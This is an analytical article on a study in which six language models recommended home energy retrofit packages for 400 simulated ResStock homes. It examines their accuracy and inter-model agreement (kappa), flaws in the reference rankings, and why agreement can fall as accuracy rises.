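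### The homes, the packages and the prompt

The researchers took 400 homes from the 550,000 simulated in ResStock. They spread the sample evenly over the 147 combinations of 49 states and three housing types (single-family, multi-family and manufactured, or "mobile", homes), with two or three homes in each. Wyoming's mobile homes therefore count about as much as California's detached houses, and the averages describe these 400 homes rather than American housing as a whole. NREL's *One Row of Data Is Not One Real House*, a guide to the dataset, recommends at least 1,000 homes for estimates about the real housing stock. A smaller sample can still show how models compare on the same homes.

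The study's 49 states are probably the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia. The journal version lists only Hawaii as excluded, but according to NLR's *Data*, a page from the same laboratory under its new name (the National Laboratory of the Rockies), ResStock added both Alaska and Hawaii in its 2025 release, which came after the one that the study used.

ResStock records 389 parameters for each home. The researchers kept 28 that affect energy use and that most households could supply, such as the county, floor area, window type, heating fuel, thermostat settings and number of occupants. They left out technical measures such as the climate zone and expected the models to infer the climate from the location. Another language model, GPT-4o, then turned each table of parameters into a description in a householder's words.

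The prompt listed the sixteen packages with their features and costs, told the model to act as a "house retrofit specialist", and described the home. The model had to name the package with the greatest carbon dioxide reduction and the one with the shortest payback period. The prompt included no simulation results, so the model had to estimate the energy savings itself.

The ten merged categories for scoring were these:

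| Heat pump | Heat pump only | With sealing and insulation | With sealing, insulation and electric appliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-source, electric backup | Packages 1, 2, 3 | Packages 6, 7, 8 | Packages 11, 12, 13 |
| Air-source, existing system as backup | Package 4 | Package 9 | Package 14 |
| Ground-source | Package 5 | Package 10 | Package 15 |
| None | – | Package 16 | – |

### Accuracy

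The models did much better on carbon dioxide than on payback.

| Goal and scoring | Average of six models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO2, Top-1 | 39.9% | 25.5% (Grok 3) | 54.5% (Gemini 2.0) |
| CO2, Top-3 | 70.1% | 53.8% (Grok 3) | 86.3% (Gemini 2.0) |
| CO2, Top-5 | 79.9% | 68.5% (DeepSeek R1) | 92.8% (ChatGPT o3) |
| Payback, Top-1 | 11.0% | 6.5% (Gemini 2.0) | 14.3% (DeepSeek R1) |
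| Payback, Top-3 | 28.0% | 15.0% (Grok 3) | 44.0% (Gemini 2.0) |
| Payback, Top-5 | 34.8% | 19.5% (Grok 3) | 52.5% (Gemini 2.0) |

If the reference ranking also covers the ten merged categories, a random choice among them would be correct for 10% of homes at Top-1, 30% at Top-3 and 50% at Top-5. Every model beat those figures on carbon dioxide. On payback, the average model did about as well as a random guess at Top-1 and Top-3 and clearly worse at Top-5. Gemini 2.0 found the single best payback category least often but one of the best three most often.

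The researchers also examined which facts about a home influenced each model's choices. They trained random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each model's choices and the reference answers from the 28 facts. County, state and the layout of the home's spaces mattered most for most models and for the reference. Grok 3 differed on carbon dioxide, where its choices depended heavily on the heating fuel, the type of cooking range and the water heater's fuel. The researchers suggest this may explain its low accuracy. County may matter less than these results suggest, because random forests can overstate the importance of a fact with many possible values, and the United States has more than 3,000 counties.

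Only ChatGPT o3 and DeepSeek R1 showed detailed reasoning. Both estimated the home's current energy use, lowered that estimate to account for better insulation, divided the remaining demand by the efficiency of the new equipment, estimated the savings from new appliances, and compared the totals. These steps resemble an engineer's, but the models assumed many of the inputs, and the researchers report that different assumptions led to different recommendations.

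### Agreement

*Large Language Models for Building Energy Retrofit Decision-Making* reports Fleiss' kappa for correctness agreement but not raw agreement. If every model answered for all 400 homes, the pooled share of correct answers equals the average accuracy, so raw agreement can be calculated from average accuracy and kappa. For carbon dioxide at Top-1, chance agreement is 0.399² + 0.601² = 0.520. With a kappa of −0.015, raw agreement is 0.520 − 0.015 × 0.480 = 0.513. The last column shows raw agreement calculated this way for each row.

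| Goal and scoring | Average accuracy | Correctness kappa | Raw correctness agreement (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO2, Top-1 | 39.9% | −0.015 | 51% |
| CO2, Top-3 | 70.1% | 0.184 | 66% |
| CO2, Top-5 | 79.9% | 0.280 | 77% |
| Payback, Top-1 | 11.0% | 0.203 | 84% |
| Payback, Top-3 | 28.0% | 0.195 | 68% |
| Payback, Top-5 | 34.8% | 0.285 | 68% |

For carbon dioxide at Top-1, knowing that one model was right about a home gave almost no information about whether another was right. The other kappas are positive but low. The researchers describe the payback values as "fair", although 0.195 falls in the "slight" band of Landis and Koch's scale.

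The models agreed even less on which packages to choose. Fleiss' kappa was negative for both goals, and Cohen's kappa was near zero or negative for almost every pair of models. The one exception was Grok 3 and Claude 3.7, which showed slight positive agreement for the carbon dioxide goal.

The models sometimes gave the same advice even though their kappas were negative. With an average accuracy of 39.9% and raw correctness agreement of 51.3%, an average pair of models was right together on 15.6% of homes, and so chose the same category on at least that many. Since selection kappa was negative, chance agreement must have been above 15.6%. It would be only 10% if the models used all ten categories equally, so they must have chosen some more often than others.

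To see how each model affected agreement, the researchers calculated leave-one-out kappa, which is Fleiss' kappa without that model. If the value rises, the missing model had been lowering agreement. On carbon dioxide, leaving out ChatGPT o3 or Gemini 2.0 gave the highest values, with a peak of 0.335 at Top-5, compared with 0.280 for all six models. These two were also the most accurate models on this goal, with accuracy above 45% at Top-1, 80% at Top-3 and 90% at Top-5.

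On payback, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3.2 agreed least with the other models. Leaving out one model raised the group's kappa from 0.203 to at most 0.296 at Top-1, from 0.195 to at most 0.227 at Top-3, and from 0.285 to at most 0.315 at Top-5.

### Where accuracy and agreement move in opposite directions

The study's results allow several comparisons between accuracy and correctness agreement, and they do not all point the same way.

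| Comparison | Accuracy | Correctness kappa | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payback against CO2, both at Top-1 | 11.0% against 39.9% | 0.203 against −0.015 | Opposite |
| ChatGPT o3 and Gemini 2.0 against the other models, on CO2 | Higher | Lower | Opposite |
| Payback, from Top-1 to Top-3 | Rises from 11.0% to 28.0% | Falls from 0.203 to 0.195 | Opposite, but only just |
| Payback, from Top-3 to Top-5 | Rises from 28.0% to 34.8% | Rises from 0.195 to 0.285 | Same |
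| CO2, from Top-1 to Top-5 | Rises from 39.9% to 79.9% | Rises from −0.015 to 0.280 | Same |

The kappas for the two goals differ greatly at Top-1 but are almost equal under the looser Top-3 and Top-5 scoring. At Top-3, kappa is 0.184 for carbon dioxide and 0.195 for payback, although accuracy is 70.1% for carbon dioxide and 28.0% for payback.

The researchers base their statement that accurate models tend to diverge from the rest on the comparison between models. The statement depends on two of the six models and on one goal. The payback results are a partial counterexample, because Gemini 2.0 was among the models that agreed least with the others but had the lowest Top-1 accuracy of the six. Low agreement therefore does not identify an accurate model, even within this study.

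Payback kappa fell by only 0.008 from Top-1 to Top-3, which is too small a change to support a conclusion. Raw agreement fell much further, from 84% to 68%.

All these comparisons concern correctness agreement. An owner sees only selection agreement, which was low for nearly every pair of models, accurate or not. The study therefore does not show that an owner could recognise the more accurate models by their unusual recommendations.

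### How one model changes the result

The preprint by Shu and Zhao included a seventh model, ChatGPT o1, which the journal version omits without explanation. The results for the other six models appear to come from the same answers in both versions. For example, average Top-3 accuracy on payback was 26.1% for seven models and 28.0% for six. Seven times the first average minus six times the second is 14.7%, which matches, within rounding, the preprint's 15.0% for ChatGPT o1. The same calculation for carbon dioxide gives ChatGPT o1 accuracies of about 32% at Top-1, 67% at Top-3 and 74% at Top-5, each a little below average.

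Without this one model, every correctness kappa is lower:

| Goal and scoring | Kappa, seven models | Kappa, six models |
|---|---|---|
| CO2, Top-1 | 0.025 | −0.015 |
| CO2, Top-3 | 0.258 | 0.184 |
| CO2, Top-5 | 0.359 | 0.280 |
| Payback, Top-1 | 0.258 | 0.203 |
| Payback, Top-3 | 0.231 | 0.195 |
| Payback, Top-5 | 0.315 | 0.285 |

The kappas fell because ChatGPT o1 agreed with the other models more than they agreed with each other. Seven models form 21 pairs and six form 15, so subtracting the six-model total agreement from the seven-model total gives the total for the six pairs that include ChatGPT o1. On carbon dioxide, the two models in these pairs were, on average, both right or both wrong for about 60% of homes at Top-1, 76% at Top-3 and 83% at Top-5. The other pairs averaged 51%, 66% and 77%.

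Some conclusions depend on whether ChatGPT o1 is included. At Top-1 on carbon dioxide, agreement is slightly above chance with it and slightly below chance without it. At Top-3 and Top-5, the seven models agreed more on carbon dioxide, which was also the goal with higher accuracy, than on payback. Without ChatGPT o1, the remaining six agreed more on payback, though the differences are tiny. The contrast between the goals at Top-1 and the rise in carbon dioxide kappa under looser scoring are safer findings because they appear with or without ChatGPT o1.

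Fleiss' kappa describes agreement among six particular models, which the researchers chose because they were widely discussed. Six other models could have produced quite different values.

### Which model agreed with Grok 3

The two versions also differ on which pair of models agreed most. In the preprint, Shu and Zhao report that ChatGPT o1 and Grok 3 had the highest correctness agreement on carbon dioxide at every scoring level, and "perfect agreement" on payback. In the journal version, they instead name ChatGPT o3 and Grok 3, and describe the pair's agreement as moderate.

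The journal's claim is hard to reconcile with its other results. It describes ChatGPT o3 as one of the two models that agreed least with the others on carbon dioxide. One sentence in its discussion lists ChatGPT o3 both among the models that align closely with their peers and among those that diverge from them.

The reported accuracies provide a further check, because unequal accuracies limit correctness kappa. At Top-3, ChatGPT o3 was right for more than 80% of homes and Grok 3 for 53.8%. Their kappa could not exceed about 0.45, even if ChatGPT o3 was right about every home that Grok 3 got right. At Top-5, ChatGPT o3 was right for 92.8% of homes. The researchers place Grok 3 near the bottom, where the lowest score was 68.5%. If Grok 3 scored 70%, its kappa with ChatGPT o3 could be at most about 0.31, which is below Landis and Koch's "moderate" band, while its kappa with ChatGPT o1, which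 scored about 74%, could be as high as about 0.9.

The preprint's account is therefore more credible for carbon dioxide. The researchers most likely made an editing mistake, replacing the name ChatGPT o1 with ChatGPT o3 when they removed the older model. ChatGPT o3 and Grok 3 may still have agreed moderately on payback, but the journal's pairing is not good evidence that an accurate model and an inaccurate one agreed closely.

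### Models that gave every home the same answer

In some cases, a model recommended the same package for all 400 homes, so the researchers could not calculate which facts had influenced the choice. These uniform recommendations also affect how to read the selection kappas.

The researchers interpret the negative values as less consistency than chance would produce. This is arithmetically correct, but it does not mean that the models made opposing judgments about individual homes. A model that never changes its answer has a Cohen's kappa of zero with any model that varies. If six models each give one fixed answer, and no two give the same one, their Fleiss' kappa is −0.2. Negative values may therefore mean only that several models had different fixed preferences.

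Fixed answers may also explain the perfect agreement between ChatGPT o1 and Grok 3 on payback. Shu and Zhao report that the two models were right and wrong about exactly the same homes at all three scoring levels, yet every selection kappa for payback was near zero or negative. If both models had varied their recommendations and matched each other, their selection kappa would have been high. If both instead recommended the same single package for every home, they would be right and wrong about the same homes, but their selection kappa would be undefined and might appear as zero. An owner who consulted both models would then have received the same advice every time, despite the near-zero kappa.

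### Problems with the reference rankings

The payback ranking has a serious weakness. It depends on yearly energy bill savings, which the researchers took from ResStock. In an issue report, ResStock's maintainers state that this release calculates electricity and energy bills incorrectly. They say the error has a large effect on bill savings and makes some of the figures nonsensical. NLR's *Public Datasets*, the official download page, also carries a warning about it. Neither version of the study mentions the error or a correction for it.

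Some of the models' apparent failures on payback may therefore be errors in the reference, but we cannot tell how many without recalculating the bills. The payback correctness kappas are also uncertain, because a wrong reference answer changes which models count as right. The error does not affect the selection kappas, which do not use the reference, or the carbon dioxide ranking, which does not use bills.

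The payback formula also causes a problem for packages that raise a home's bills, which can happen when electric heating replaces cheap gas heating. Dividing the cost of such a package by a negative saving gives a negative payback period, which would come first in a list sorted from shortest to longest. The study describes sorting packages this way but gives no rule for those with negative payback periods.

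The carbon dioxide ranking is more reliable, but it also depends on the set of emissions results used, which the study does not identify. White and colleagues explain that ResStock gives four sets, based on different assumptions about the future electricity grid, and they recommend comparing several. A cleaner grid favours packages that replace gas with electricity, so the best package for some homes may differ between sets.

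ResStock applies none of the sixteen packages to high-rise homes with shared heating and cooling systems, so no package saves anything in these homes and there is no best answer. It also does not apply ground-source heat pumps to any home with a shared system. Multi-family homes make up about a third of the sample, and the researchers do not state whether they removed the affected homes. Manufactured homes make up another third, and White and colleagues list them among the types of housing that ResStock represents poorly or not at all.

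### Uncertainty, repeated answers and newer models

The researchers give 95% confidence intervals for accuracy but none for kappa. The 1979 standard error formula for Fleiss' kappa is unsuitable for most confidence intervals but works for testing whether a kappa differs from zero. With 400 homes, six models and two possible marks (right or wrong), the standard error is √(2 / (400 × 6 × 5)), or about 0.013. Kappas between roughly −0.025 and 0.025 are therefore compatible with no agreement beyond chance. The six-model kappa of −0.015, the value nearest zero, is within this range. Confidence intervals for the larger kappas would require a bootstrap on the original answers.

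The study also does not measure how consistent each model's answers are between runs. The researchers observed that repeating or slightly rephrasing a question sometimes changed the recommendation, but they do not report how often. If a model's answers vary considerably between runs, that variation may explain some of the disagreement between models.

Some models named two or three packages when asked for the single best one for each goal. The study does not explain how the researchers chose which one to score, and a different rule could change both accuracy and agreement.

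It is also unclear whether the models answered independently for each home. The researchers told the models in the prompt that they would evaluate multiple homes, and warn that earlier answers in a conversation can influence later ones. They recommend resetting the conversation but do not state whether they did so between homes. If one conversation covered many homes, a model might have repeated its earlier recommendation, which could account for some of the fixed answers. The 400 answers would then also contain less independent information than the confidence intervals assume.

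The six models date from early 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released stronger ones. The accuracies and kappas therefore apply only to the six tested and don't show what a current chatbot would recommend.

*Catalyzing Informed Residential Energy Retrofit Decisions via Domain-Specific LLM*, a follow-up from the same university, suggests that training can improve language models' weak payback advice. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on simulation results for more than 500,000 homes. They calculated energy costs from their own simulations instead of using ResStock's bills. On 2,000 homes kept out of the training data, the best measure for payback was among the model's three recommendations in 93.3% of usable answers, up from 49.8% before training. For carbon dioxide, the figure rose from 79.3% to 98.9%.

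These scores are not comparable with the Top-3 accuracies in the 2025 follow-up study. In that study, the model made three recommendations per goal instead of one. It chose from nine single measures, including solar panels, so picking three at random would succeed a third of the time. The study also tested only the trained model and its untrained version, and did not measure whether better training makes different models' recommendations agree more.

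## Why agreement can fall when accuracy rises

In the retrofit study, the two models with the best carbon dioxide recommendations had the lowest agreement with the other models in which homes they got right. One would expect agreement to rise with accuracy. If each home has one best package, models that find it more often should recommend the same package more often, while models that miss it have many other packages to choose from and should agree less. By the same argument, a model that differs from the rest is probably wrong.

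Results from other tasks support the argument. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes an earlier finding that two neural networks with the same design, trained from different random starting settings, agree on roughly as many cases as they get right. This holds if the networks' combined confidence matches their success rate. In the paper's own comparisons, which also cover networks of different designs, agreement was closest to accuracy for the better-performing pairs.

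*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) reports an even tighter link between agreement and accuracy for models that read eye-test charts. The study used the most common answer across all the models and settings in place of an answer key. GPT in its fast mode matched this consensus on 97.2% of symbols and read 97.0% correctly. The figures for Grok were 67.7% and 64.1%, and for Gemini 44.2% and 43.0%. Across eight combinations of model and mode, the correlation between the two measures was 0.998.

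That correlation depends on the consensus being correct, as it was on most of the charts. Matching the consensus is then almost the same as being correct. The researchers note one exception, a chart on which every symbol pointed right. The models tended to answer "right" whatever the symbols showed, so on that chart they could agree because of this tendency rather than because they had read the symbols.

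The retrofit models were usually wrong at Top-1, with average accuracies of about 40% for carbon dioxide and 11% for payback. When accuracy is this low, the argument that agreement rises with accuracy has several problems.

### Agreement between models that are usually wrong

Correctness agreement counts two wrong answers as a match. Suppose two models have the same accuracy, p, and knowing whether one is right about a home gives no information about whether the other is. Both are right on p² of the homes and both are wrong on (1 − p)², so their raw correctness agreement is p² + (1 − p)².

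| Accuracy of each model | Both right | Both wrong | Same correctness | Same choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1% | 79% | 80% | 10% |
| 40% | 16% | 36% | 52% | 20% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 28% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 58% | 50% |
| 93% | 86% | Under 1% | 87% | 87% |

As accuracy rises, raw correctness agreement falls until both models are right half the time, then rises. Two models with 11% accuracy agree on 80% of homes, almost entirely because both are wrong.

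The last column shows selection agreement for a list of ten categories, assuming that each model spreads its wrong answers evenly over the other nine. Selection agreement rises with accuracy once accuracy is above 10%, the rate expected from random guessing. The original argument therefore holds for selection agreement as long as wrong answers are scattered, but it fails for correctness agreement, which the retrofit researchers compared with accuracy.

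When the accuracies differ, Geirhos and colleagues give the expected agreement of two independent models as ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the accuracies. The same expression can be written as

½ + 2(a − ½)(b − ½)

Two unrelated models are both right or both wrong in less than 50% of cases whenever one is right more than half the time and the other less than half. Improving only one model lowers this rate if the other is wrong more often than right. For example, Grok 3 was right about carbon dioxide for 25.5% of homes at Top-1. An unrelated model with the same accuracy would match its correctness on 62% of homes. If that model improved to 54.5%, the accuracy of Gemini 2.0, the figure would fall to 48%.

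The difference in average accuracy between the study's two goals accounts for most of their difference in raw agreement. At Top-1, raw agreement was 33 percentage points higher for payback than for carbon dioxide. If errors were unrelated, the two average accuracies alone would produce a difference of 28 points.

Kappa, however, subtracts the agreement that unrelated errors would produce, so the U-shaped curve cannot explain why kappa was also lower for carbon dioxide (−0.015 compared with 0.203).

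### What kappa measures once accuracy is removed

A little algebra shows what is left. Let r be the share of homes on which both models are right. They are both wrong on 1 − a − b + r, so observed agreement is 1 − a − b + 2r. Chance agreement is the same expression with ab in place of r, because independent models are right together on ab of the homes. Putting both into the formula for kappa gives

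kappa = 2(r − ab) / (a + b − 2ab)

Kappa is positive if the models are right together more often than independent models would be, and negative if they are right together less often. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) derive an equivalent formula for comparing a model with a panel of people. They describe kappa as a measure of whether two raters find the same cases difficult. A model can become more accurate without its remaining errors becoming more similar to another rater's.

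In their experiment, they asked 45 vision models to name objects from 80 black silhouettes and compared the answers with those of ten people on the same images. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those 34 matched the people's errors as consistently as the people matched one another's. In 37% of model pairs, the more accurate model had the lower kappa.

Athreya and Malladi conclude that kappa can vary freely for given model accuracies. This is true only within limits, because r cannot exceed the accuracy of the less accurate model.

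### How an accuracy gap limits kappa

Call the higher accuracy a and the lower one b. Agreement is greatest when the stronger model is right about every home that the weaker one gets right, which makes r equal to b. Substituting this into the formula gives the highest possible kappa:

maximum kappa = 2b(1 − a) / (a + b − 2ab)

For Gemini 2.0 and Grok 3 at Top-1 on carbon dioxide, the accuracies are a = 0.545 and b = 0.255. Kappa can therefore be at most (2 × 0.255 × 0.455) / 0.522 = 0.232 / 0.522 = 0.44. Because the accuracies differ by 29 percentage points, exactly one of the two models must be correct on at least 29% of homes, however similar their methods are.

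The same gap in accuracy between two models lowers their maximum possible correctness kappa more when both accuracies are near 0% or 100%. Accuracies of 55% and 46% allow a kappa of up to 0.82, while 99% and 90% allow only 0.17. The limit depends on the ratio between the models' odds of being right, which are 99 to 1 at 99% accuracy but only 9 to 1 at 90%. Two highly accurate models can therefore have a very low kappa just because one is slightly more accurate.

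Klein and colleagues separate the two influences on kappa by extending their example of a rater that copies another's answers. When the raters' accuracies differ, kappa is the share of answers copied multiplied by a factor that depends on the mismatch. Applied to right-or-wrong marks, in their model Gemini 2.0 could copy up to 61% of Grok 3's marks if it is right about every remaining home. Kappa would then be only 0.44. Klein and colleagues point out that a model can therefore appear less similar to people just because it is more accurate. They recommend testing on cases that the people get right half the time, because the factor is then 1 and kappa equals the copied share whatever the model's accuracy.

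The next table gives the limit for the most and least accurate models in each part of the retrofit study, beside the kappa of the whole group.

| Goal and scoring | Highest and lowest accuracy | Maximum kappa for that pair | Fleiss' kappa of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO2, Top-1 | 54.5% and 25.5% | 0.44 | −0.015 |
| CO2, Top-3 | 86.3% and 53.8% | 0.31 | 0.184 |
| CO2, Top-5 | 92.8% and 68.5% | 0.29 | 0.280 |
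| Payback, Top-1 | 14.3% and 6.5% | 0.59 | 0.203 |
| Payback, Top-3 | 44.0% and 15.0% | 0.37 | 0.195 |
| Payback, Top-5 | 52.5% and 19.5% | 0.36 | 0.285 |

At Top-1 on carbon dioxide, accuracy gaps do not explain a group kappa near zero, because even the pair with the most unequal accuracy could have reached a kappa of 0.44. They may explain much more at Top-5, where ChatGPT o3's kappa with DeepSeek R1 could be at most 0.29. Leaving out one of the two leading models raised the group's kappa, but part of that rise would have occurred even if the same homes had been difficult for those models as for the others. *Large Language Models for Building Energy Retrofit Decision-Making* describes the two models' judgments as diverging from the rest, but it does not separate the arithmetic effect of unequal accuracy from a real difference in which homes the models got wrong.

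### What six unrelated models would score

Fleiss' kappa is slightly negative when models' errors are unrelated but their accuracies differ, so the group kappa of −0.015 doesn't necessarily mean that the models tended to succeed on different homes.

*Diversity of Ensembles for Data Stream Classification* (2019) gives Fleiss' kappa for right-or-wrong answers as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For models with average accuracy p̄, the expected disagreement is 2p̄(1 − p̄), because Fleiss' method treats every model as having the average accuracy.

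The observed disagreement comes from pairs of different models. Two independent models with accuracies a and b disagree on a + b − 2ab of the cases. Averaging this over all pairs gives

2p̄(1 − p̄) + 2 Var(p) / (n − 1)

where Var(p) is the variance of the accuracies, the average squared distance from their mean. Unequal accuracies add the second term, which the pooled chance calculation leaves out. Dividing by the expected disagreement and subtracting from 1 gives

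kappa under independence = −Var(p) / ((n − 1) p̄(1 − p̄))

The formula gives zero if all the accuracies are equal and a small negative number otherwise. For carbon dioxide at Top-1, the six accuracies average 39.9% and range from 25.5% to 54.5%. The formula gives a kappa of about −0.006 if the other four accuracies are all near the average, where the variance is smallest, and about −0.017 if they are at the two extremes, where it is largest. The observed −0.015 is between these values, as expected if the models' errors are unrelated, although 400 homes are too few to rule out a weak relationship.

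A group kappa near zero could also result from two opposite effects cancelling out. Some homes are probably harder than others for every model, which would raise kappa. If each model tends to recommend a different package, that would lower kappa, because two different recommendations for the same home cannot both be right at Top-1.

Suppose that Model F recommends package 13 for every home and Model G recommends package 15, so they are never both right. If each package is best for 40% of the homes, the models match in correctness only on the remaining 20%, where both are wrong. Chance agreement is 52%, so kappa is (0.20 − 0.52) / 0.48 = −0.67. If each package is instead best for only 10% of the homes, both models are wrong on 80%, chance agreement is 82%, and kappa is −0.11. The models disagree about every home in both examples, yet the more accurate pair has a much lower kappa. In general,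 two models that each have accuracy p and are never both right have a kappa of −p / (1 − p).

This is one way kappa itself can fall as accuracy rises. It may have happened in the retrofit study, where selection kappas were near zero or negative and some models gave all 400 homes the same answer. The published results don't include the individual recommendations needed to check. They do show that unrelated errors are enough to explain the carbon dioxide kappa. The positive payback kappa is harder to explain, because it means the models tended to be right and wrong about the same homes.

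### A shared wrong rule

Models that use the same faulty rule give the same wrong answers, whereas the argument that agreement rises with accuracy assumes that wrong answers differ. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes the general mechanism for trained classifiers. If a misleading cue accompanies the right answer in the training data, different models may all learn to rely on it. Their errors are then no longer independent, and they agree more often.

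The retrofit researchers found a possible example of such a rule. When they asked for the measure with the shortest payback period, most models chose the one with the lowest upfront cost and ignored the savings. But the cheapest measure does not always pay back fastest. Sealing and insulation that cost $2,000 and save $80 a year take 25 years to pay back, while a $5,100 heat pump that saves $340 a year takes 15.

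A model that selected retrofits by cost alone would find some of the measures with the shortest payback, such as new lighting, but miss others, such as solar panels. In the simulations in *Catalyzing Informed Residential Energy Retrofit Decisions via Domain-Specific LLM*, these two measures together made up about two-thirds of the top-three entries for shortest payback. Their prices differ widely, though. For a home with 150 square metres of floor and the same area of roof, the study's price formulas give about $170 for lighting and $26,000 for solar panels.

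A hypothetical group of six models shows how such a rule affects agreement. A model that follows the rule is right only for the 10% of homes where the cheapest package has the shortest payback. A model that drops the rule is right for 40% of the homes, and its errors are unrelated to any other model's.

| Models still following the rule | Average accuracy | Raw correctness agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
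|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 15% | 86% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 20% | 74% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 65% | 0.07 |
| 0 | 40% | 52% | 0.00 |

Here accuracy rises while both raw agreement and kappa fall. Five models still follow the rule, and the sixth, which is the most accurate, lowers the group's agreement. Leaving it out would raise kappa from 0.45 to 1. Agreement also rose when the retrofit researchers left out their most accurate models on carbon dioxide.

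The researchers measured accuracy and kappa, and when they examined the models' answers, they observed models choosing the lowest-cost option. They do not report how many models did this or for how many homes. This rule may have caused the agreement on payback, and the less typical models may have abandoned it, but both claims are inferences. Abandoning a bad rule also doesn't guarantee a better answer. Gemini 2.0 differed from the other models on payback and still had the lowest Top-1 accuracy.

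Models can apply the same rule for payback and still name different packages, so the near-zero selection kappas for payback don't rule out a shared rule. For the 150-square-metre house with a 10-kilowatt heat pump, sealing and insulation (package 16) cost between $1,300 and $6,300, and a standard heat pump (package 1) costs $5,100. A model that assumes low insulation prices would choose package 16, and one that assumes high prices would choose package 1. Package 4, which keeps the existing heating system as backup, costs the same as package 1. The three packages belong to different scoring categories. If none of them has the shortest payback, models that choose different ones are all wrong but still disagree.

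The payback ranking relies on unreliable bill savings figures, which could produce a similar pattern. If the ranking put the wrong package first for a home, several models that gave good answers for that home would all be counted as wrong.

Researchers with the original answers could test this explanation by calculating kappa separately for homes where the cheapest package has the shortest payback and homes where it does not. Models that follow the rule all answer correctly in the first group and incorrectly in the second. If the rule explains the agreement, kappa should be much lower within each group than across all homes.

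The evidence of a shared rule is weaker for carbon dioxide. The researchers report that some models assumed electric equipment should always replace equipment that burns fossil fuel. Claude 3.7 and Grok 3 both gave heating fuel a relatively high weight, and they were the only pair with positive selection agreement on this goal. A shared rule about fuel would fit these results, but the study did not test for one.

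### Changing the wording, and leaving the group by accident

The researchers tried to correct the payback rule by adding "considering both initial investment and energy cost savings" to the prompt. The models then discussed both factors, but their final recommendations often stayed the same. The researchers give no accuracy or kappa for the revised wording, so its effect on agreement is unknown.

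An everyday question shows more clearly how models can share a rule. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven openly available models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive. Six models preferred walking in all six versions of the question, apparently because the distance is short. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in every version.

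On a question like this, agreement falls as the first models get it right and rises again as the rest do. Seven models form 21 pairs. If all seven had incorrectly answered "walk", every pair would have agreed. With one correct model, 15 pairs agree, and with three or four, only 9 would. Agreement would return to 100% only when all seven were correct.

Li and colleagues then examined why GPT-OSS-120B was right. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, for which walking is sensible when the shop is near. If a model's decision depended on the need to bring the car, distance would not affect its preference for driving to the car wash. Distance had a large effect in all seven models, and the curves for the two trips had the same shape. GPT-OSS-120B used the same distance-based rule as the other models but answered differently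 because its preference for walking was weak, even for coffee 10 metres away.

Their larger test shows how to detect this. It pairs each question with a nearly identical one in which the hidden requirement no longer applies, for example by asking about moving a lamp instead of a couch. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right action almost every time when the requirement applied, but it chose the same cautious action in 18% of answers when the requirement did not apply. A prompt that had raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 percentage points on an earlier set of questions did not improve how well its choices tracked the requirement in the paired test. A similar test for retrofits would pair homes that differ in one fact, such as the price of gas, so that the cheapest package has the shortest payback in only one of them. A model that weighs savings should recommend different packages for the two homes.

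### Where disagreement has to end

Falling agreement cannot continue all the way to perfect accuracy. If a home has only one correct package, two models that recommend different packages cannot both be right, so every disagreement requires at least one error. The share of homes on which they disagree therefore cannot exceed the sum of their error rates:

maximum disagreement = (1 − a) + (1 − b)

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, prove a version of this limit for models that sort cases into two classes. If the best model has an error rate R and a competing model's is at most ε higher, the two disagree on at most 2R + ε of the cases. In their example, four models each classify 75 of 100 points correctly and no two make errors on the same points, so any two disagree on 50 points, which is the limit.

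Models of nearly equal accuracy can still disagree substantially. Marx and colleagues studied predictions of whether criminal defendants would reoffend, using a dataset compiled by the news organisation ProPublica. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one disagreed with it about more than 17% of the people.

The table below shows the limits for two equally accurate models. The last column gives the correctness kappa if the models never get the same case wrong.

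| Accuracy of each model | Maximum disagreement | Minimum selection agreement | Lowest possible correctness kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% | −1.00 |
| 75% | 50% | 50% | −0.33 |
| 90% | 20% | 80% | −0.11 |
| 95% | 10% | 90% | −0.05 |
| 99% | 2% | 98% | −0.01 |

Two models' accuracies guarantee some agreement only when they add up to more than 100%. In the retrofit study, no model's Top-1 accuracy on carbon dioxide exceeded 54.5%, so every pair could have disagreed on at least 91% of homes. Two models that were each 90% accurate would have to recommend the same package for at least 80% of homes.

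Kappa does not have to rise with this guaranteed agreement. Two models that are each 99% accurate give the same recommendation for at least 98% of homes, but if their errors are unrelated, their correctness kappa is zero.

The ceiling also depends on each home having only one correct package. If the scoring accepts any of the three best packages, two models can both be right about every home without ever recommending the same package for a home.

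## What happens when near-best answers count as correct

Top-3 and Top-5 scoring give credit for near-best options, because an owner who takes the second-best package may lose little. Counting more recommendations as correct can change accuracy and correctness agreement, but selection agreement stays the same because the recommendations don't change.

### Why engineers accept near-best options

Lau and Ho (1997) call this approach goal softening in *Universal Alignment Probabilities and Subset Selection for Ordinal Optimization*. They studied design problems with so many options, and such noisy simulations, that insisting on the true best is like "hitting one speeding bullet with another". A designer can instead look for any option in a good-enough set, such as the best 5%, which is far easier. If a designer draws 1,000 designs at random, the chance that none of them is in the best 5% is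 about 5 × 10⁻²³.

Counting near-best answers as correct also helps when the ranking contains errors. Lau and Ho point out that the design that looks best in a noisy simulation is often unlikely to be the true best, but it can be almost certain that at least one of the apparent top 50 is in the true top 50. Similarly, a small simulation error that swaps the first and second packages for a home doesn't change the Top-3 score.

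Looser scoring gives less protection against an error that moves a whole group of packages in the ranking. ResStock's maintainers report that the dataset's bills for retrofitted homes used a default electricity rate from the simulation software instead of the intended state averages. A wrong electricity price has a larger effect on packages that use more electricity, so it could push a good package out of the top five.

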